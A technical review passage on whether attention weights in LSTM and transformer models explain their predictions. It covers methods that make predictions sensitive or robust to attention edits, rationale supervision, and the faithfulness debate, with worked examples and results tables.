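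The Diversity LSTM also reduced the share of attention on punctuation, from 28.6% to 3.1% on Yelp and from 34.0% to 13.8% on Amazon. Fifteen computer science graduates compared heat maps from the two models and preferred the Diversity LSTM's as explanations for 72% of Yelp reviews, 62% of SNLI pairs, 88% of Quora pairs and 99% of questions in the first bAbI task.

### Training a model to change its output

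The regulariser that rewards sensitivity grew out of the 2019 translation tests by Moradi and colleagues. Permuting the attention weights preserved only 33% of function words and 6% of content words, while removing the largest weight preserved 52% and 15% respectively. The content words most often preserved under at least one edit included "bit" (88% of occurrences), "course" (87%) and "thank" (83%). These words often belong to set phrases such as "of course", which the decoder can probably complete from the words it has already produced.

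Another edit kept the largest weight unchanged and spread the remaining attention evenly over the other source words. It preserved 86% of both function words and content words. Most outputs therefore depended on how much attention the word with the largest weight received, and hardly at all on how the model divided the rest.

For the 2021 study, Moradi and colleagues measured the share of output words that change under all three main edits: zeroing the largest weight, uniform weights and permutation. The permutation test is generous, because it tries several permutations until one changes the output. A count of changed words has no useful gradient, so for training they replaced it with the log-probability of the model's original output word $\hat y$ under edited attention:

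$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \sum_{e} \lambda_e \log p(\hat y \mid \text{edit } e)$$

Minimising the second term lowers the probability of the original word after an edit. The version with all three edits used factors of 0.5 for zeroing, 0.375 for uniform weights and 0.125 for permutation.

A model trained on this loss from the start learned poorly, because it had to change its translations before it could produce good ones. Moradi and colleagues therefore trained the system normally first and then continued with the new loss. They also capped the size of the log-probability at 2.5 for each output word, because it can otherwise fall without limit and outweigh the translation task. With one edit, the reward stops growing once the original word's probability has fallen to about 8%.

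The training increased the share of words that changed under all three edits. On German–English, the share rose from 76% to 89% for content words and from 32% to 86% for function words. On Czech–English, it rose from 78% to 89% and from 33% to 82%. Translation quality did not suffer in a separate comparison of three runs per model, with extra training for the baseline. Average BLEU rose from 19.7 to 20.4 on Czech–English and from 24.9 to 25.2 on German–English.

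More concentrated attention does not explain the result. Moradi and colleagues measured the entropy of the attention weights on a scale from 0 (all attention on one word) to 1 (uniform weights). Entropy rose slightly, from 0.23 to 0.27 on Czech–English and from 0.29 to 0.32 on German–English. They also trained a model with a penalty on entropy, which made attention much more concentrated but did not make the output more sensitive.

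A translation decoder, unlike the text classifiers, can ignore the attention and rely on its own record of the words produced so far. The large gain for function words suggests that the training mainly made the decoder depend more on attention, which is how Moradi and colleagues interpret the gain. These results do not show that the reward removes leakage between hidden states. Moradi and colleagues note that the loss could apply to any model that outputs probabilities, but they tested it only on translation.

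### Which directions each objective changes

Conicity depends on how hidden states spread in every direction, but a binary classifier uses only their component along its weight vector $w$. A model can satisfy the diversity penalty by spreading its hidden states at right angles to $w$, which would not make it fragile. An LSTM with 256 outputs, the size used on IMDB, has many directions in which to do this. The greater sensitivity to permutation is therefore an experimental finding and does not follow from low conicity. It may occur because the leaked signal in an ordinary LSTM lies partly along $w$.

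A reward for sensitivity has a more targeted effect. Take a text that the classifier correctly labels positive, with probability $p$ under learned attention and $p'$ under uniform weights. If the reward has a factor of $\lambda$ and the learned weights stay fixed, the gradient for a hidden state is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_t} = -\left[(1-p)\,\alpha_t - \frac{\lambda(1-p')}{T}\right] w .$$

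The gradient always lies along $w$, so spreading the states in directions that do not affect the classifier's output does not reduce this loss. A training step moves heavily attended states towards the positive side and can move states with little attention towards the negative side.

This could push neutral words well past the decision boundary. In the earlier ten-word text with one strong word at +4, if training lowers the correct class's probability under uniform weights to 8%, where the cap takes effect, the other nine words must score about −3.1 on average. With 0.8 of the attention on the strong word, the model still gives the correct class a probability of 0.93. However, moving as little as 0.36 of the attention now flips the prediction, whereas at least 0.69 had to move when the nine words scored −0.5.

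In a negative text, the same loss would push neutral words towards positive scores. The hidden state for "the" would then depend on the label of the whole text, as it does under leakage, but with the opposite sign. Tying prevents this by keeping "the" near the same vector in every text. Without tying, a classifier trained for sensitivity might become very fragile to changes in attention weights while its hidden states still represented their context more than their own words. This follows from the loss for a linear classifier, but Moradi and colleagues did not examine hidden states in this way.

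A different form of the reward avoids giving credit for a signal shared by all positions. Rašajski et al. (2026), in *Causal Supervision of Attention for Affective Behaviour Analysis*, study facial behaviour and train the difference between the outputs under learned and random attention to predict the true label. In a linear classifier, the difference between the two logits is

$$z - \tilde z = \sum_t (\alpha_t - \tilde\alpha_t)\, s_t ,$$

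where $\tilde\alpha_t$ are the random weights. Both sets of weights sum to one, so adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. Leakage that raises all the scores equally cannot reduce this loss, whereas it does reduce the ordinary task loss.

### Does sensitivity carry over to other edits?

Moradi and colleagues also trained each model with one of the three edits and tested it on all three. The table gives the percentage of German–English output words that changed, with content words first and function words second.

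| Edit used in training | Zero the top weight | Uniform | Permuted | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81, 45 | 90, 48 | 93, 64 | 76, 32 |
| Zero the top weight | 91, 87 | 95, 95 | 98, 97 | 87, 82 |
| Uniform | 81, 60 | 98, 100 | 91, 95 | 80, 58 |
| Permuted | 85, 74 | 95, 97 | 97, 98 | 82, 72 |
| All three | 91, 87 | 98, 100 | 98, 99 | 89, 86 |

Training on one edit helps with the others, as Moradi and colleagues emphasise, but much less for content words than for function words. Training on uniform weights did not make content words more sensitive to zeroing, and their sensitivity to permutation fell slightly, from 93% to 91%. On Czech–English, the same training raised sensitivity to zeroing only from 83% to 84%. Training on zeroing, however, carried over to every other test in both languages.

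The weighted average may explain the difference. Suppose two words in a ten-word text each score +4 and have 0.4 of the attention, while the other eight each score −3 and share the remaining 0.2. The logit is 2.6. Uniform weights lower it to −1.6 and flip the prediction, but zeroing one strong word and renormalising leaves it at 1.7, because the other strong word then has two-thirds of the attention. A model can therefore respond to uniform weights without depending on any single word. If a model depends on its top word, uniform weights and most permutations will also affect it, because they take attention away from that word. A translation decoder is not linear, so this is only an analogy for Moradi and colleagues' results.

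A nonlinear decoder could also learn to detect the edit itself. The plain average of all the source states may be unlike any vector that learned attention produces, and the decoder could change its output whenever it receives such a vector. It might also detect zeroing. The 2019 system renormalised the remaining weights, but the 2021 paper describes setting the largest weight to zero without mentioning renormalisation. If the weights were not renormalised, the resulting vector would be unusually short.

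Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, warn that erasing part of an input may change the prediction because the result is unlike the training data, not because an important feature is missing. Training on edited attention makes the edited vectors familiar to the model, but it also teaches the model to change its output when it receives them. Tests with the same edits cannot separate this learned reaction from a general dependence on attention. Edits left out of training would be more informative. One candidate is reversed attention, from *Counterfactual Attention Learning for Fine-Grained Visual Categorization and Re-identification* (2021), which trains image classifiers against altered attention. Reversed attention subtracts each value from the largest, so the most attended places become the least attended.

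Random attention adds less variety than it might seem to. Rašajski et al. generate the weights by drawing a number for each position from a standard normal distribution and applying a softmax. With 200 positions, the largest weight is typically only about 5%, so the weighted average is usually close to the one from uniform weights.

Moradi and colleagues also trained and tested only with large edits, so their results don't show how the training affects sensitivity to small ones. In a linear classifier, sensitivity to a large edit carries over to partial versions of it. If the full edit takes the logit from 2.6 to −2.4, moving the weights just over halfway is enough to flip the prediction. But a nonlinear decoder's output could stay the same until the edit was almost complete. *CAR-MIL* starts from an objective that balances reaching a chosen prediction against staying close to the original,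 which would favour smaller edits than a fixed rule such as uniform weighting. Moradi and colleagues also leave open whether their training affects robustness to small changes in the input, such as typing errors.

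## Regularising the attention weights instead of the hidden states

Moradi and colleagues trained models to change their output when the attention changes. Most other work that regularises attention directly has different aims. Some methods train models to keep their predictions when the attention changes, and others make the weights sparser, sharper or more focused on the words that people consider important. These studies usually measure accuracy, the stability of the attention weights, or how well the weights agree with another ranking of the words. Hardly any edit the trained model's attention to see whether its predictions flip, and a model can do well on all the usual measures while its predictions remain easy to flip.

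### Adversarial training on attention scores

Adversarial training exposes a model to small changes chosen to do the most damage. Kitada and Iyatomi (2021), in *Attention Meets Perturbations*, apply such changes to the attention scores of a bidirectional LSTM, before the softmax. Each training step first computes the ordinary loss and its gradient $g$ with respect to the attention scores $u$. It then shifts the scores by a distance $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, recomputes the prediction and adds the new loss to the old one:

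$$r = \epsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}, \qquad L = L_{\text{task}}(u) + \lambda\, L_{\text{task}}(u + r)$$

Kitada and Iyatomi set $\lambda = 1$ and chose $\epsilon$ by validation performance. One gradient step only approximates the worst change of size $\epsilon$, but an exact search at every training step would be slow.

In a linear classifier the gradient is $g_t = (p-y)\,\alpha_t\,(s_t - z)$, as derived earlier. In a positive text, the shift therefore lowers the attention score of every word whose word-level score is above the logit and raises the others. The earlier example text has one word at +4 and nine at −0.5. If the strong word starts with 0.3 of the attention, a shift of size 1 reduces its weight to 0.13 and the logit from 0.85 to 0.08. The prediction flips at a shift of 1.17, compared with 3.29 if the strong word starts with 0.8 of the attention.

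A variant called interpretable adversarial training builds each word's shift from the differences between its attention score and those of the other words. It rescales each word's set of differences to length one, which magnifies them when the scores are nearly equal. Kitada and Iyatomi expected this to produce clearer contrasts between words.

The table gives F1 or accuracy with the attention weights unchanged, followed by the Pearson correlation between attention weights and gradient-based word importance. The random-noise column is a control in which the shift has a random direction.

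| Dataset | Ordinary | Random noise | Adversarial | Interpretable adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 79.3, 0.65 | 81.9, 0.53 | 81.7, 0.85 | 82.2, 0.88 |
| IMDB | 88.8, 0.79 | 89.8, 0.63 | 90.0, 0.82 | 90.2, 0.86 |
| AG News | 95.3, 0.82 | 96.1, 0.79 | 96.1, 0.84 | 96.2, 0.89 |
| SNLI | 78.6, 0.76 | 79.2, 0.57 | 79.2, 0.79 | 79.3, 0.82 |
| bAbI 2 | 45.1, 0.46 | 80.6, 0.58 | 82.3, 0.63 | 85.4, 0.71 |

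Random noise produced most of the performance gain, so the gain is weak evidence about whether the model resists the worst changes. The correlation, however, usually fell with random noise and rose with adversarial shifts.

Kitada and Iyatomi also describe their method as robust to the size of the perturbation, $\epsilon$. They trained 100 models with $\epsilon$ between 0 and 30, and validation performance stayed almost constant, whereas it fell when they applied large adversarial changes to the word embeddings instead. This shows that the training method still works when $\epsilon$ is badly chosen. The trained models used their own attention weights during validation, so the result does not show whether their predictions would stay the same with uniform or permuted weights.

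### Virtual adversarial training

Ordinary adversarial training needs labels, because it looks for the shift that most increases the loss. Kitada and Iyatomi (2021), in *Making Attention Mechanisms More Robust and Interpretable with Virtual Adversarial Training*, replace that loss with the change in the model's own prediction:

$$r = \underset{\lVert r\rVert \le \epsilon}{\arg\max}\; \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid u)\,\Vert\, p(\cdot \mid u + r)\big)$$

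KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. Training reduces this divergence alongside the ordinary loss. The method again uses a gradient to approximate the worst shift. The gradient is zero when there is no shift, so virtual adversarial training normally starts from a small random shift.

With two classes, the divergence for a small change $\Delta z$ in the logit is about $\tfrac{1}{2}p(1-p)(\Delta z)^2$. It therefore penalises changes in either direction, even when the original prediction is wrong. Of the objectives in this section that retrain the whole network, this one comes closest to penalising fragility directly, though only for small changes.

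The extra term requires no labels, so it can also use unlabelled text. For SST, Kitada and Iyatomi added 50,000 sentences from a general language-modelling corpus, about seven times the number of labelled ones. F1 rose to 83.2 on SST and 92.5 on IMDB. Virtual adversarial training on the word embeddings, also with unlabelled text, reached 83.0 and 92.2, so applying it to attention added only 0.1 to 0.3 points. Choosing unlabelled sentences that resembled the training texts hardly changed F1, but it raised the correlation with gradients from 0.90 to 0.94 on SST for the interpretable variant.

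They also compared attention with passages that people had marked as evidence in film reviews. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when every marked word ranks above every unmarked one, rose from 0.33 for the ordinary model to 0.40, and to 0.42 for the interpretable variant. A model trained on the human markings scored 0.50.

The evidence for a better correlation with gradients is weaker on SST than on the other datasets. The first article gives the ordinary model's correlation on SST as 0.652 and the second gives it as 0.852, although both give 0.852 for ordinary adversarial training. One of the two figures for the ordinary model is probably a misprint. If 0.852 is correct, ordinary adversarial training did not improve the correlation on SST.

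The second article treats better prediction performance as evidence of greater robustness. It does not report predictions under edited attention weights, even though its training objective concerns those predictions.

### Concentration and agreement

A model can satisfy these objectives in two ways. It can concentrate its attention on a confident word, so that a limited shift leaves enough weight there, or it can make the word-level scores agree, so that it no longer matters where the attention goes. The table compares the two for a shift of size 5 in the ten-word text.

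| Model | Logit | Logit after the shift | Mass needed to flip | Logit under uniform weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 0.3 on the strong word | 0.85 | −0.49 | 0.19 | −0.05 |
| Concentration, 0.98 on the strong word | 3.91 | 0.41 | 0.87 | −0.05 |
| Agreement, weak words raised to +2 | 2.60 | 2.00 | impossible | 2.20 |

Both changes preserve the prediction during adversarial training, but only agreement also protects it against uniform weights.

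Adversarial training may encourage agreement. The loss gradient for a hidden state is $(p-y)\,\alpha_t\,w$, so a word that gets more attention gets a stronger push towards the correct class. In the altered copy of the original ten-word text, the nine weak words hold almost all the attention, and the model gives the correct class a probability of only 0.38. Each weak word gets a push about three times as strong as from the unaltered text. If the encoder can use context to raise those words' scores, adversarial training pushes it to do so more strongly than ordinary training does. Tying would oppose this, but adversarial training on attention has no such restriction.

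### SEAT

Hu and colleagues set three conditions for a replacement set of attention weights, which they call SEAT, for "stable and explainable attention". The new weights must give nearly the same prediction as the original ones. The words with the largest weights must be mostly the same. And adding any small vector $\delta$ to the new weights must hardly change the prediction. Writing $\alpha$ for the original weights, $\tilde\alpha$ for the new ones and $y(\cdot)$ for the resulting prediction, the objective is

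$$\min_{\tilde\alpha}\; D\big(y(\tilde\alpha), y(\alpha)\big) + \lambda_2\, L_{\text{top-}k}(\alpha, \tilde\alpha) + \lambda_1 \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le R} D\big(y(\tilde\alpha), y(\tilde\alpha+\delta)\big),$$

averaged over texts. $D$ is binary cross-entropy. The overlap between two lists of top words has no useful gradient, so $L_{\text{top-}k}$ instead adds up the differences between the old and new weights on the top $k$ words of each list. Hu and colleagues set $k = 7$, which is over a third of an average SST sentence, with $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 1000$.

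SEAT first takes several gradient steps to find the most damaging perturbation $\delta$, pulling it back within the radius $R$ after each step. It then updates the attention weights to reduce the whole objective, and repeats the two stages. Kitada and Iyatomi take one gradient step and alter the scores before the softmax, whereas SEAT alters the weights themselves, which is closer to an attention edit.

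The definition replaces only the attention weights and keeps the hidden states and classifier. In a linear classifier, this greatly limits what SEAT can achieve. If $\delta$ sums to zero, so that the weights still sum to one, the logit changes by

$$\sum_t \delta_t\, s_t,$$

which does not depend on $\tilde\alpha$ at all. The most damaging $\delta$ of a given size moves the logit equally far whatever the attention weights are. In the ten-word text, a $\delta$ of length 0.2 can lower the logit by 0.85. This brings the probability from 0.70 to 0.50 if the strong word has 0.3 of the attention, but only from 0.96 to 0.90 if it has 0.8. New attention weights can therefore make the prediction more stable only by moving it further from the decision boundary. The choice of cross-entropy favours this as well, because the cross-entropy between two identical predictions is close to zero only if both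 are confident. Agreement between words would require changes to the encoder or classifier, which the published algorithm does not update.

Hu and colleagues tested stability by retraining models with different random seeds, adding noise to a word's embedding, and replacing words with synonyms. Each of these also changes the hidden states, so the experiments do not test the third condition directly. Across seeds, SEAT's attention varied less than ordinary attention on SST, tweets labelled for hate speech, and Rotten Tomatoes film reviews.

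The table shows how embedding noise affects a bidirectional LSTM trained on SST. The first numeric column is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the attention weights with and without noise, and the second is the reported change in the prediction.

| Method | Change in attention | Change in prediction | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 0.027 | 18.64 | 0.809 |
| Adversarial training on embeddings | 0.020 | 0.81 | 0.798 |
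| Random noise on attention | 0.034 | 1.27 | 0.772 |
| Adversarial training on attention | 0.028 | 1.66 | 0.779 |
| SEAT | 0.00000002 | 0.78 | 0.802 |

Hu and colleagues define the change in prediction as total variation distance, which cannot exceed 1, so these figures must be on some other scale. At most they show how the methods rank. SEAT came first, barely ahead of adversarial training on the embeddings, which does not regularise attention. SEAT's attention weights hardly moved. That helps someone who wants a consistent heat map, but it does not measure resistance to edits, since a model with uniform attention would also have perfectly stable weights.

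An ablation, which removes parts of the objective to measure their effects, also raises doubts about what makes the predictions steadier. With somewhat stronger noise, the reported change in the LSTM's predictions was 20.4 for ordinary attention, 1.2 with only the stability term added and 1.7 with only the top-words term added. The top-words term provided most of the improvement by itself, even though it does not involve perturbations.

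### Sparse and sharpened attention

Other methods change the shape of the attention distribution without simulating an attack on it. Meister and colleagues replaced the softmax with sparsemax, which gives a word with attention score $u_t$ the weight $\max(u_t - \tau, 0)$ and sets the threshold $\tau$ so that the weights sum to one. For attention scores of 2, 1.5 and 0.2, the softmax gives weights of 0.56, 0.34 and 0.09, while sparsemax gives 0.75, 0.25 and 0. They also used sparsegen, a related function with adjustable sparsity.

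Sparse attention protects a prediction against small changes to the weights if the few words that keep nonzero weight have confident scores. It does not ensure that the other words' scores support the same prediction. A hidden state with zero weight receives no gradient from the classifier at its own position, so training affects its word-level score only through the parameters it shares with other positions. Uniform weights would then bring many of these scores, which training has constrained only indirectly, into the average.

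Meister and colleagues mostly tested whether sparse attention identifies influential words. In the LSTM on IMDB, the rank correlation between attention and the effect of deleting a word from the input fell from 0.31 with softmax to 0.25 with sparsemax. On 20 Newsgroups it rose from 0.17 to 0.23, and on SST it barely changed. The correlation on IMDB also declined as they gradually increased sparsity.

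The results for hidden states look much better. With sparsemax, the correlation between a hidden state's attention weight and the effect of removing that state was 0.98 or 0.99 on all three datasets, compared with between 0.49 and 0.79 for softmax. Much of this correlation is arithmetic, because sparsemax gives many states zero weight. Removing those states leaves the average unchanged, so they are tied at zero in both rankings.

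Meister and colleagues' direct measurements give little support to their suggestion that sparse attention may lead the encoder to spread information across more hidden states, which could make the word-level scores agree. They scored how evenly the input words influence each hidden state, from 0 for a single word to 1 for all words equally. In the LSTM, sparsemax changed this score from 0.71 to 0.72 on IMDB, from 0.75 to 0.68 on 20 Newsgroups and from 0.93 to 0.91 on SST.

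One of their experiments does alter the attention of trained models. They froze the parameters taken from a trained LSTM and optimised the attention to differ as much as possible from the original. The divergence came close to its maximum, and accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.76 on IMDB, from 0.82 to 0.76 on SST and from 0.91 to 0.78 on 20 Newsgroups. When they trained an entirely new model to attend elsewhere, accuracy did not fall. However, they do not say whether the frozen models used softmax or sparsemax, and they report only one frozen LSTM per dataset. The experiment therefore confirms that large changes to attention can reduce an LSTM's accuracy, but it cannot show whether sparsity makes the drop larger or smaller.

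An entropy penalty, like the one Moradi and colleagues tested on translation, sharpens attention while keeping the softmax. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues, 2025) applied this penalty to a bidirectional LSTM. A mild penalty brought attention closer to human annotations. A stronger one reduced the F-score on a sentence-pair task from 0.815 to about 0.793, and in one example it left attention only on "with" in one sentence and "rug" in the other. Concentrating attention increases the margin only if the chosen word gives a confident prediction on its own. The task loss favours such words, but the entropy penalty does not, because it is the same whichever word is chosen.

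In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) found a similar problem in transformers. In their task, the model is given a sequence of instructions to write, ignore or read a bit, and must answer each read with the most recently written bit. They trained models on sequences in which about 80% of the instructions were "ignore" and tested them on sequences with 98% or 10%. A one-layer LSTM made no errors in any of 100 training runs. The transformers made occasional errors on both kinds of test sequence.

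Liu and colleagues then added penalties to sharpen attention, such as the entropy of the weights or the negative of the largest weight. These reduced errors about tenfold but did not eliminate them, and some models attended sharply to the wrong write instruction. Training on the rare kinds of sequence worked much better, and 6 of 25 runs had no detected errors.

The weighted average suggests why sharpening helps and why errors remain. Suppose the correct write instruction has 0.6 of the attention and a word-level score of +4, while the other 0.4 goes to instructions that score −4. The logit is 0.8. Sharpening the largest weight to 0.95 raises the logit to 3.6, which makes the correct answer much harder to overturn. But if the largest weight is on an incorrect instruction, the same sharpening gives −3.6, and the mistake becomes harder to overturn too. The tests changed the input sequences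 rather than the attention weights, so the remaining errors do not measure how easily a change in attention would flip a prediction.

### Supervision by human rationales

Human rationales are words that annotators mark as the reasons for a label. Several methods train attention to match these rationales by penalising the difference between them. Nguyen and colleagues found that this made the LSTM's attention more plausible on all three datasets and preserved the F-score on two of them. They also tried a target that was easier to produce, built mainly from nouns, verbs and adjectives, which helped on two datasets but had little effect on posts labelled for hate speech. They measured agreement with annotators and ordinary performance, but not how easily changing the attention weights flips a prediction.

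Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, tested whether moving a transformer's attention towards rationales changes what the model relies on. They trained the model on SST with a penalty on the attention in its top layer, and measured agreement with the rationales as the probability that a rationale word ranks above another word. For top-layer attention, this probability rose from 36% to 79%. For two methods that trace influence through all the layers, it rose from 59.0% to 64.5% with one and barely changed with the other, from 58.5% to 58.4%. They conclude that the model satisfied the penalty in the top layer and continued to use much the same words in the layers below.

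Requiring the penalty to stay close to its minimum and applying it to attention combined across all layers forced a wider change. Agreement on the first of the two tracing methods then rose to 87.9%, but F1 on the SST test set fell from 94.4 to 91.1. In the usual setup, a model can apparently redirect its top-layer attention with almost no loss in performance. This would be easy if many hidden states in that layer supported the same answer. However, the lower layers were also trained on the new objective, so this is not equivalent to editing a finished model.

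Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, regularised BERT, a widely used pretrained transformer, and its successor DeBERTa towards either human rationales or, as a control, randomly chosen words, taken from outside the rationales where possible. Both targets often improved performance by similar amounts, especially with only 100 or 200 training texts. On texts with shuffled labels, both also slowed overfitting. Herrewijnen and colleagues think most of the benefit comes from added noise. This resembles the result for random shifts in the attention scores of LSTMs.

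Human rationales did help when the training data contained a misleading shortcut. In some film reviews, Herrewijnen and colleagues ended sentences with exclamation marks if the review was positive and question marks if it was negative. When 75% of the training reviews had this pattern, an unregularised BERT had an F1 of 0.55 on normal reviews. With one form of the penalty, human rationales raised this to 0.83, while random words in their place raised it to 0.57. With human rationales, the model had therefore learned to use other evidence when the shortcut was absent. But when the punctuation indicated the wrong class, BERT still followed it, and its F1 stayed at or near zero even with human rationales. These tests altered the texts and did not directly change the attention weights.

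A recent alternative uses no annotations. In *Calibrating Transformer Attention via Task-Space Sensitivity Feedback*, Yawei Liu deletes words chosen in proportion to their attention, then trains attention to favour the words whose deletion changes the model's representation most. Llama3-8B's accuracy on SST rose by 15.8 points to 84.0%. Deleting words also changes the hidden states, so this feedback does not isolate the effect of the attention weights either.

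### Evidence from trained models

The indirect evidence on whether a regularised model relies on concentration or agreement is mixed. None of these studies reports word-level scores, which would show this directly.

In the heat maps that Kitada and Iyatomi show for SST sentences, adversarial training tends to put strong attention on a few words, which supports concentration as an explanation. Their results on the second bAbI task also suggest that agreement among the hidden states cannot be the whole explanation. The encoder reads the story without the question, so the story's hidden states cannot all support the right answer, yet adversarial training raised accuracy from 45.1% to 82.3%. Any resistance to altered scores on that task must therefore come from attention that favours the right words by a wide margin.

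For single texts, there are some signs of agreement. Hu and colleagues added embedding noise to two kinds of recurrent classifier on four datasets. Adversarial training on attention made the predictions steadier in all eight comparisons but made the attention weights less steady in seven. Agreement would keep predictions steady while the attention weights move. Highly concentrated attention should instead make the weights steadier, because lowering the strong word's attention score by 0.1 reduces a weight of 0.30 by 0.02 but a weight of 0.98 by only 0.002. However, the noise also changes the hidden states, and adversarial training may have made the encoder itself less sensitive to the noise.

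The training runs with large values of $\epsilon$ also suggest that the models may not have relied on concentration alone. To withstand a shift of size 30 that way, the strong word in the ten-word text would need an attention score about 32 above the others. Raising the other words' scores above zero would work for a shift of any size. But Kitada and Iyatomi report only performance with unaltered attention, so their models may have failed on the altered copies while still learning from the ordinary ones.

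Testing the model with uniform attention weights would distinguish between the two explanations. A model that relies on agreement should keep most of its predictions, while one that relies on concentration should lose about as many as the base model, or more. A model that relies on concentration might still resist small edits well, so the smallest attention mass that flips each prediction would again be a fairer measure of success than the drop in F1.

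## Does fragility show that attention explains the prediction?

Researchers who try to protect predictions from changes in attention treat fragility as a defect, but Tutek and Šnajder consider it an advantage. They argue that a fragile model has fewer alternative explanations for its decision, which makes its attention weights more credible. Tutek therefore aims for the largest possible drop in F1 after the weights are edited. In the abstract of their 2022 article, Tutek and Šnajder present the average drop of 0.14 as an improvement in faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the prediction.

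### The argument and its gap

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If attention explains a prediction, different attention should give a different prediction.
2. Tying and masked-word training usually make predictions change when the attention changes.
3. The attention of models trained in these ways is therefore a more faithful explanation.

The first premise comes from the debate that Jain and Wallace started. *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* states it similarly: if attention is an explanation, alternative weights that give the same prediction would seem to be equally plausible explanations. The drops in F1 under tying support the second premise on most datasets.

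The conclusion does not follow, because the first premise makes sensitivity necessary for explanation but not sufficient. Sensitivity could still be evidence of faithfulness if unfaithful attention rarely passed the test, but unfaithful attention can pass it easily.

Suppose a review of ten tokens, including the full stop, is negative only because of "terrible", and the encoder carries that signal to the full stop. The hidden state at the full stop scores −4 and gets 0.8 of the attention. The other nine states, including the one for "terrible", each score +0.5. The logit is −3.1, and uniform weights would raise it to +0.05, flipping the prediction. The model is fragile, but a heat map would highlight the full stop rather than "terrible", the word that caused the prediction.

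The word with the most attention can also oppose the prediction. Suppose "dull" scores −4 with 0.3 of the attention, "film" scores +0.5 with 0.5, and eight other words score +0.5 and share the rest. The logit is −0.85, so the prediction is negative, and uniform weights again flip it. Yet "film", which has the most attention, pushes towards the positive class.

Tying helps with the misplaced signal at the full stop, for a reason that has little to do with fragility. If every hidden state equalled the embedding of its word, deleting a word from the text would have exactly the same effect as zeroing its weight and renormalising, because the other states and attention scores would stay the same. The logit would change by

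$$z_{-t} - z = \frac{\alpha_t}{1-\alpha_t}\,(z - s_t),$$

where $z_{-t}$ is the logit without word $t$. An attention edit would then directly show the effect of a word. In an ordinary LSTM it does not, because deleting a word also changes the states of its neighbours. The closeness of each state to its word is therefore a better reason to trust a tied model's attention than the drop in F1 is.

Even with perfect tying, the attention weight is only part of the formula. Deleting "film" would lower the logit by 1.35 and deleting "dull" would raise it by 1.35, although their weights are 0.5 and 0.3. A heat map of $\alpha_t$ alone therefore doesn't show the size or direction of a word's effect.

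Tutek and Šnajder recognise part of this gap. After reporting the drops in F1, they write that they still have to determine whether a high weight on a hidden state faithfully measures the importance of the corresponding word.

### Whether an explanation must be the only one

Wiegreffe and Pinter also reject the first premise. They write that "Existence does not entail exclusivity", meaning that attention offers one explanation of a prediction, and the existence of another does not make it false. One of the reviews they show praises "brilliant and moving performances". If a model attends to "brilliant", shifting that attention to "moving" might not change the prediction, but the model could still have used "brilliant" to make it. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) similarly concludes from Jain and Wallace's results only that observing one attention pattern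 does not prove that the pattern is necessary or the only valid explanation.

No classifier of this kind could satisfy the first premise, taken literally, for a text of ordinary length. A review has many attention weights but only one output, so infinitely many sets of weights give exactly the same output, however fragile the model is. Tying can make a random set of weights less likely to preserve the prediction, but the explanation would still not be unique.

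A more reasonable requirement is that the prediction changes when attention moves away from all the words that support it. Attention could then shift between "brilliant" and "moving" without changing the prediction. Uniform and permuted weights test this requirement only roughly, because they are set without regard to which words support the prediction.

How much uniqueness matters also depends on what counts as an explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that some researchers ask only for an account of a decision that people find plausible. Several such accounts can coexist, and people have to judge them. If an explanation must instead show how the input led to the output, they accept that uniqueness is a meaningful requirement. They agree that attention does not show this when a model can produce very different attention for the same prediction.

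### Attention that a trained model could produce

Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that there might be no single trained model that could produce all of Jain and Wallace's edited weights, so they proposed tests that retrain the model.

"Attention is not not Explanation" dropped the two news datasets after a baseline with uniform attention weights showed that the models did not need attention for them. On the negative diabetes notes, attention varied so much between random seeds that it was less surprising that Jain and Wallace's search found very different weights.

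The most demanding test trains an adversary, the second model that imitates the first while attending elsewhere. With $y_a$ and $\alpha_a$ for the adversary's predictions and attention, and $y_b$ and $\alpha_b$ for the base model's, the loss for each text is

$$L = \text{TVD}(y_a, y_b) - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\Vert\, \alpha_b).$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to making the attention differ from the base model's. The table gives F1 for the base model, the uniform baseline and two adversaries. For the adversaries, the number after the comma is the average Jensen-Shannon divergence of their attention from the base model's. The first adversary has the highest F1 among those with a divergence above 0.4.

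| Dataset | Learned attention | Uniform from the start | Best adversary above 0.4 | Adversary with $\lambda = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775, 0.409 | 0.643, 0.693 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942, 0.481 | 0.872, 0.693 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823, 0.514 | 0.821, 0.624 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906, 0.405 | 0.885, 0.691 |

The best adversaries matched the base model's F1 almost exactly. The divergence is at most $\ln 2$ times the attention mass moved, so on average they placed at least 58% of their attention differently. Pushing the attention almost as far away as possible lowered F1 below the uniform baseline on the hospital notes, but barely lowered it on SST. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that models with quite different attention exist, but that Jain and Wallace's search greatly exaggerates how freely attention can vary.

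They then tested whether the adversaries' attention is as informative as the original. They trained a small network that processes each word separately, with its attention weights fixed to values from another source. The table shows its F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the small network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
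| Ordinary LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary with $\lambda = 0.001$ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

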